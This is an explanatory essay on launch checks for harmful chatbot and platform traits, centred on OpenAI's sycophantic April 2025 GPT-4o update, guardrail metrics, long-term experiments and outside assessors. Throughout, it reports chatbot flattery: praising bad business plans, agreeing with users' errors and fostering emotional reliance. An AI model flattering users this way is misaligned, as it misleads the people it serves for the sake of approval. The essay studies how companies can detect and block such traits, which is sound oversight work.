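A test for a trait protects users only if a bad result can hold up a release. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Behavior team noticed the flattery in the coming update, but nothing required the company to address the team's concerns before launch, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

A check forces a decision only if it stops the release until a named person has said yes or no to the trait. Otherwise a busy manager can let the trait through just by not replying.

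### What became of OpenAI's promises

Within days of withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to change how it launched models:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts could block one, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
- It would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch.
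- It would give more weight to hands-on testers and add sycophancy tests to the launch process.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected people to find the change fairly subtle.

Sycophancy tests have the best public record. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The A/B result is more convincing because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to score better without improving elsewhere. However, the same kind of scorer may also have graded the real conversations in the A/B tests.

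OpenAI has also widened its standard review. In October 2025 it introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania. The tests came with an update on which OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and they were part of the standard review by the launch of GPT-5.1 that November. In March 2026 OpenAI began to simulate long conversations, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. In the simulations that tested for emotional reliance, 94.5% of GPT-5.1 Instant's replies were acceptable, compared with 99.2% of GPT-5.3 Instant's.

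These tests cover serious harms, but OpenAI had promised to treat personality as a possible reason to block a launch too. A chatbot can give undeserved praise for a business plan to someone who is neither delusional nor attached to it. Readers also can't tell from a published score who saw it before the launch, or whether that person could have blocked the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a much clearer check, alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. But OpenAI introduced this check because Astra can find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step, which is a very different problem from flattery.

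The evidence that OpenAI kept its other two promises is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. That is useful, but partners trying out a tool for their work are not the ChatGPT users OpenAI had described, who would volunteer to test. OpenAI's release notes now mention small changes in manner, such as the October 2026 update to reduce flattering language, but users found the instruction about goblins before OpenAI had explained it.

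### A bug that won its test

OpenAI's A/B test favoured flattery partly because it counted approval. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a starker case at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where a bug in an experiment gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were more relevant by comparison.

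Two of Bing's main goals at the time were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. If the company had used those numbers to decide what to launch, it would have made its results worse on purpose. To find out what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a visit that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical user makes 10 visits a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. The bug raises queries per visit to 2.2, so a short test shows 22 queries a month, a gain of 10%. A few months later, the frustrated user visits only 8 times a month and makes 17.6 queries, 12% fewer than before the bug.

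A rise in the total can be good or bad, depending on which part of it rose. More sessions per user probably mean that people are satisfied. More queries per session may mean that they can't find anything, though fewer may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user the key metric for Bing's experiments. The number of users couldn't be the metric, because the experiment fixes how many people are in each group.

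Sessions per user would have been a poor metric for the flattering update, since people came back to that version more often. People usually notice bad search results and may try another search engine, but someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may not find out the plan is bad for months, and might visit more often in the meantime. So a company has to choose a metric that the unwanted trait doesn't improve.

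### Guardrails and the burden of proof

Teams use guardrail metrics to catch harm that the main metric misses or rewards. In *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of their textbook on A/B tests, Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that a company judging its tests by revenue alone could end up covering its site with ads. Bing weighs revenue against measures of users' experience, including sessions per user. In the chapter's example, a change greatly raised revenue without significantly worsening those measures.

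With a weighted score like Bing's, a large enough gain in revenue can still outweigh some harm to users. With a strict guardrail, a version that fails can't be released, however well it does on other measures. This makes a guardrail a good way to force a decision, provided that someone has to sign off on any exception.

However, "not significantly worse" is less reassuring than it sounds. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant had done worse on the emotional-reliance test, but not by a statistically significant amount. The company also checked the model's safety during online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable replies, so the launch may have been sound. But accepting results that are "not significantly worse" becomes a problem if a company does it release after release.

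Suppose a chatbot gives a bad reply in 5% of test conversations and its successor does so in 6%. With 1,000 conversations for each, the usual statistical test would miss the difference about five times in six. If the rate rises by another percentage point with each of the next four releases, the company could approve every one and end up with a rate of 10%. A comparison with the original version would then show the change clearly.

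A company can avoid this by using what statisticians call a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out harm above a stated size, rather than whether they show any harm. If a version is really no worse, the team would need about 7,500 conversations with each version to have a four-in-five chance of showing that it is less than one point worse. Software can run that many cheaply. But someone first has to decide that a one-point loss is tolerable, and the same person has to watch for a series of losses just under that limit.

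More guardrails also mean more false alarms. If each of 20 independent guardrails has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless version, about 64% of harmless versions will fail at least one. Teams will soon learn to ignore such a system. Retesting harmless versions on the guardrails they failed would clear most of them, but it would add a delay.

Guardrails can also protect a harmful trait, as meaningful social interactions (MSI) did at Facebook and sign-up numbers did at Amazon. Both companies made removing the trait conditional on the same metric that had rewarded it.

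### Tests that last long enough

Even a good guardrail will miss a harm that takes months to develop. Launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The paper describes a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users got a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality material, such as clickbait. These users were more active after a month, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, a team that looked only at the early results would have kept the worse feed.

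Google developed a way to measure such delayed effects on its search ads. The company wanted to know about "ads blindness", where people who have seen too many poor ads learn to ignore all ads. Simply running a long test doesn't isolate this habit, because people who see more ads also have more ads to click on, and this immediate effect is usually much larger than the slow change in their attitude. The immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the site.

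*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) adds a second stage to the experiment to measure what people learn from seeing more ads. In the first stage, one group sees extra ads for about three months while another sees the usual number. In the second, both groups see the same ads. If the first group now clicks less, the difference must come from what people learned in the first stage.

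Suppose the group with extra ads clicks 10% more than the other group during the first stage, but 6% less once both groups see the same ads. A company that stopped after the first stage would measure only the gain.

Waiting three months for an answer is awkward, so Google also found a way to track the habit as it formed. Each day it showed the extra ads to a new random group of people who had been seeing the usual number, and compared them with people who had been seeing the extra ads for weeks. Both groups saw the extra ads that day, so any difference between them again had to come from their past experience.

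Google used the results to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and says this was good for both users and the business. It had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that the quality of the ads people had already seen, and of the pages those ads led to, determined how willing they were to click on new ones.

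This is unusually good evidence for a check, because the experiment found a side effect and the company then changed its product. However, the account comes from Google's own staff, and ads blindness was costing Google money. If a long test found that an AI product's flattery harms people's friendships but keeps them subscribing, the company selling it would have no such financial reason to act.

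Like Google, the music service Pandora found a delayed effect of advertising. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, followed almost 35 million Pandora listeners for 21 months. Pandora randomly assigned them to nine groups, and the group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Extra ads reduced how long people listened and made them less likely to be listening at all by the end. The effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

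A chatbot company could borrow Google's design by giving one group a flattering version and another a franker one for three months, then giving everyone the franker one. If the first group then rejected accurate criticism more readily than the second, the company would know that the flattery had changed them, which thumbs-up ratings from the first three months couldn't show.

To measure the combined effect of many releases, a company can keep a holdout, a random group of users who get none of the changes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and has such a group. A holdout would reveal that the chatbot had become 49% more flattering over forty small releases. But its members also miss the improvements, so a chatbot company would have to keep the group small and give it urgent safety fixes.

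### Asking about something other than clicks

A longer test still depends on what the company measures. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement brings people back, and some evidence that using other signals brings them back even more often. Five of the seven platforms in their workshop already surveyed users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to that question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

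Like YouTube, other platforms have to predict most people's answers. One reported that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at only about 0.2. Such predictions can still be useful over millions of posts, but they are a weak guide to what any one person thinks of a particular post.

Broader survey questions are harder to use. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new MSI ranking and those without it. An internal document described the company's measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". The new ranking could still have affected well-being. Experiments on individual users miss how publishers respond, and an average effect of 1% could be a 10% effect on a tenth of users, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

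One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". The platform could reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers, but could do little to affect teenagers' general well-being. For a chatbot, this suggests that "Did it agree with a false claim?" would be a better guardrail than "Are you happy with the assistant?"

Some of this evidence comes from leaked documents and some from participants' accounts of private experiments, so outsiders can't check all of it. Surveys can also hide choices made by staff. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, staff had largely set the standard that users appeared to be setting. The standard may have been good, but staff should have had to defend it openly.

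### A page that someone has to sign

All these tests produce numbers, and someone still has to decide what to do about them. A one-page record could force that decision. The company and figures in the example below are invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trait | The chatbot praises business plans that expert reviewers consider bad |
| Change | 23% of 2,000 test answers, up from 20% in the current version and 14% a year ago |
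| Likely cause | More weight on thumbs-up ratings in training |
| Who benefits | Users who want encouragement; the growth team, because return visits rose by 0.8% |
| Who objects | A tester: "It told me to quit my job because I had a nice logo" |
| Options | Release now; retrain with less weight on ratings, which takes two weeks; keep the current version |
| Decision | Release now, and accept the trait at this level until the review |
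| Who signs | The vice-president for the product, who can stop the release |
| Review | In 60 days, or at once if the rate reaches 25% |
| If nobody signs | The current version stays in place |

The last line matters most for forcing a decision. Facebook's feed stayed the same while memos about anger went unanswered, but under this rule the lack of an answer would hold back the new version. The rule is harder to apply to a trait already in the product, because doing nothing keeps it. For those traits, the company would need an automatic consequence, such as going back to an earlier version if nobody renews the approval by the review date.

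The page quotes the objector directly because summaries tend to weaken objections, as may have happened to the warning about GPT-4o's flattery. It includes the figure from a year ago because the vice-president might find a rise of three points acceptable without knowing that it follows a rise of six.

A record like this wouldn't stop a bad decision. Amazon's executives had a written account of the problem when they restored the confusing sign-up page. The record would at least show who accepted the trait and when. Managers would therefore have a reason to avoid signing one, or to insist on vaguer wording, since lawyers could later use it as evidence of what the company knew.

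### Checks from outside

Regulators and outside assessors can demand answers that a company would rather not put in writing, but most of their checks cover more serious issues than how a chatbot talks to people.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering ordinary product behaviour, at least for feeds. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess certain risks every year, and also before launching a feature likely to affect those risks critically. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and senior management must regularly review and approve the company's approach to these risks.

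So a feed that favours quarrels could be covered by the law even if nobody meant it to favour them. But the company writes its own assessment, which won't include a trait that nobody has named. A yearly review is also slow for a product that changes every week. A chatbot comes under these duties only if the European Commission designates it, or its search function, as one of these very large services.

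The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a safety chapter that asks developers of the most advanced models to assess four kinds of risk before putting a model on the market. One is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition easily covers a model that could run a political influence campaign, but it probably doesn't cover a model's habit of telling people they were right to shout at their sister, unless someone shows that the habit adds up to a distortion on that scale.

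California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet people's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI where a reasonable person might think otherwise, have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Legislators removed a provision that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using the product. The law therefore still allows companies to select for the companion that people find hardest to leave.

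In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

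Outsiders still don't know whether a warning about flattery reached the person who approved the April 2025 launch. Assessors with this kind of access could find that out for a launch, but only if they looked for it. METR's published review of Anthropic in October 2026 was about catastrophic harm from misaligned models. The assessors at OpenAI can examine flattery only if their agreed scope includes it. Under either arrangement, the assessors report their findings and the company still decides what to release.

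### Pressure, delay and routine

Competition makes every check harder to keep. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley told OpenAI staff in a "Code Orange" message that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The message came with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI launched the update on which it had consulted mental health experts that same month, so safety work hadn't stopped. But a manager slightly short of the goal in December will find it much harder to reject a version that brings users back.

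That December Sam Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, Fortune (2025) reported. Delaying advertising may have temporarily spared ChatGPT one source of commercial pressure. Personalisation carries its own risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed with users' mistakes more often when given a profile of the user. The news reports are evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but they don't show that it weakened any check.

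Even a company that wants to be careful may release its next model before a long experiment on the current one ends. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and the one on GPT-5.5 Instant in May. A three-month experiment on the first model would have ended after the second came out. Hohnhold and colleagues say that long studies are expensive and take a lot of work, so Google built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. Each study gave them only one data point for it, and they had trouble predicting the effects of interface changes. A chatbot company would have to run its own series of long studies before it could build such a model.

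The slowest checks have the best evidence. Google's long experiments led it to show fewer ads, and YouTube's three months of data showed that its early loss was temporary. Sycophancy scores have some evidence too, because flattery fell after OpenAI began to measure it and train against it, but the company changed much else in GPT-5 at the same time. Explicit approval is much quicker, but OpenAI hasn't published a case of holding back a launch because of a model's personality. The decision record is only a proposal.

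Approval can also become routine, as it did with NASA's O-rings. A vice-president who receives sixty trait records with every release will sign them unread, so the company should send only the records of traits that have changed by more than an agreed amount or that somebody objects to. It can also count how often the vice-president refuses or questions a record. After forty approvals in a row without a question, somebody should ask whether the vice-president is reading the records.
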